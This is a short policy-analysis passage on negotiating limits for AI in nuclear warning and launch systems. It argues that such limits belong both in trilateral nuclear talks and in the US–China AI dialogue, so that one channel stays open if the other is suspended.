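Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests in *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) that agreements on AI in nuclear systems may be easier to reach than other agreements on AI or nuclear weapons. The centre has started a project to look for measures that Beijing and different American leaders might accept. Other experts propose putting nuclear systems off limits to AI and requiring human control over consequential cyberattacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*.

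Nuclear talks would bring in people who understand warning systems, which the Treasury-led dialogue seems to lack. They could work out what human control means in the steps before a launch decision, which the Lima statement left open. But moving all discussion of military AI into nuclear talks would expose it to suspensions like the one China ordered in 2024. Russia, which objected to wording on human control at the NPT conference, would also have a say in the three-way dialogue.

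AI should therefore be one item in the nuclear talks and also stay on the agenda of the US–China dialogue. Some duplication would be worth the staff time. If the nuclear talks stopped over Taiwan or Ukraine, American and Chinese officials could still use the AI dialogue to discuss a fault in a warning system. If a dispute over chips stopped the AI dialogue, the nuclear experts could continue their talks.
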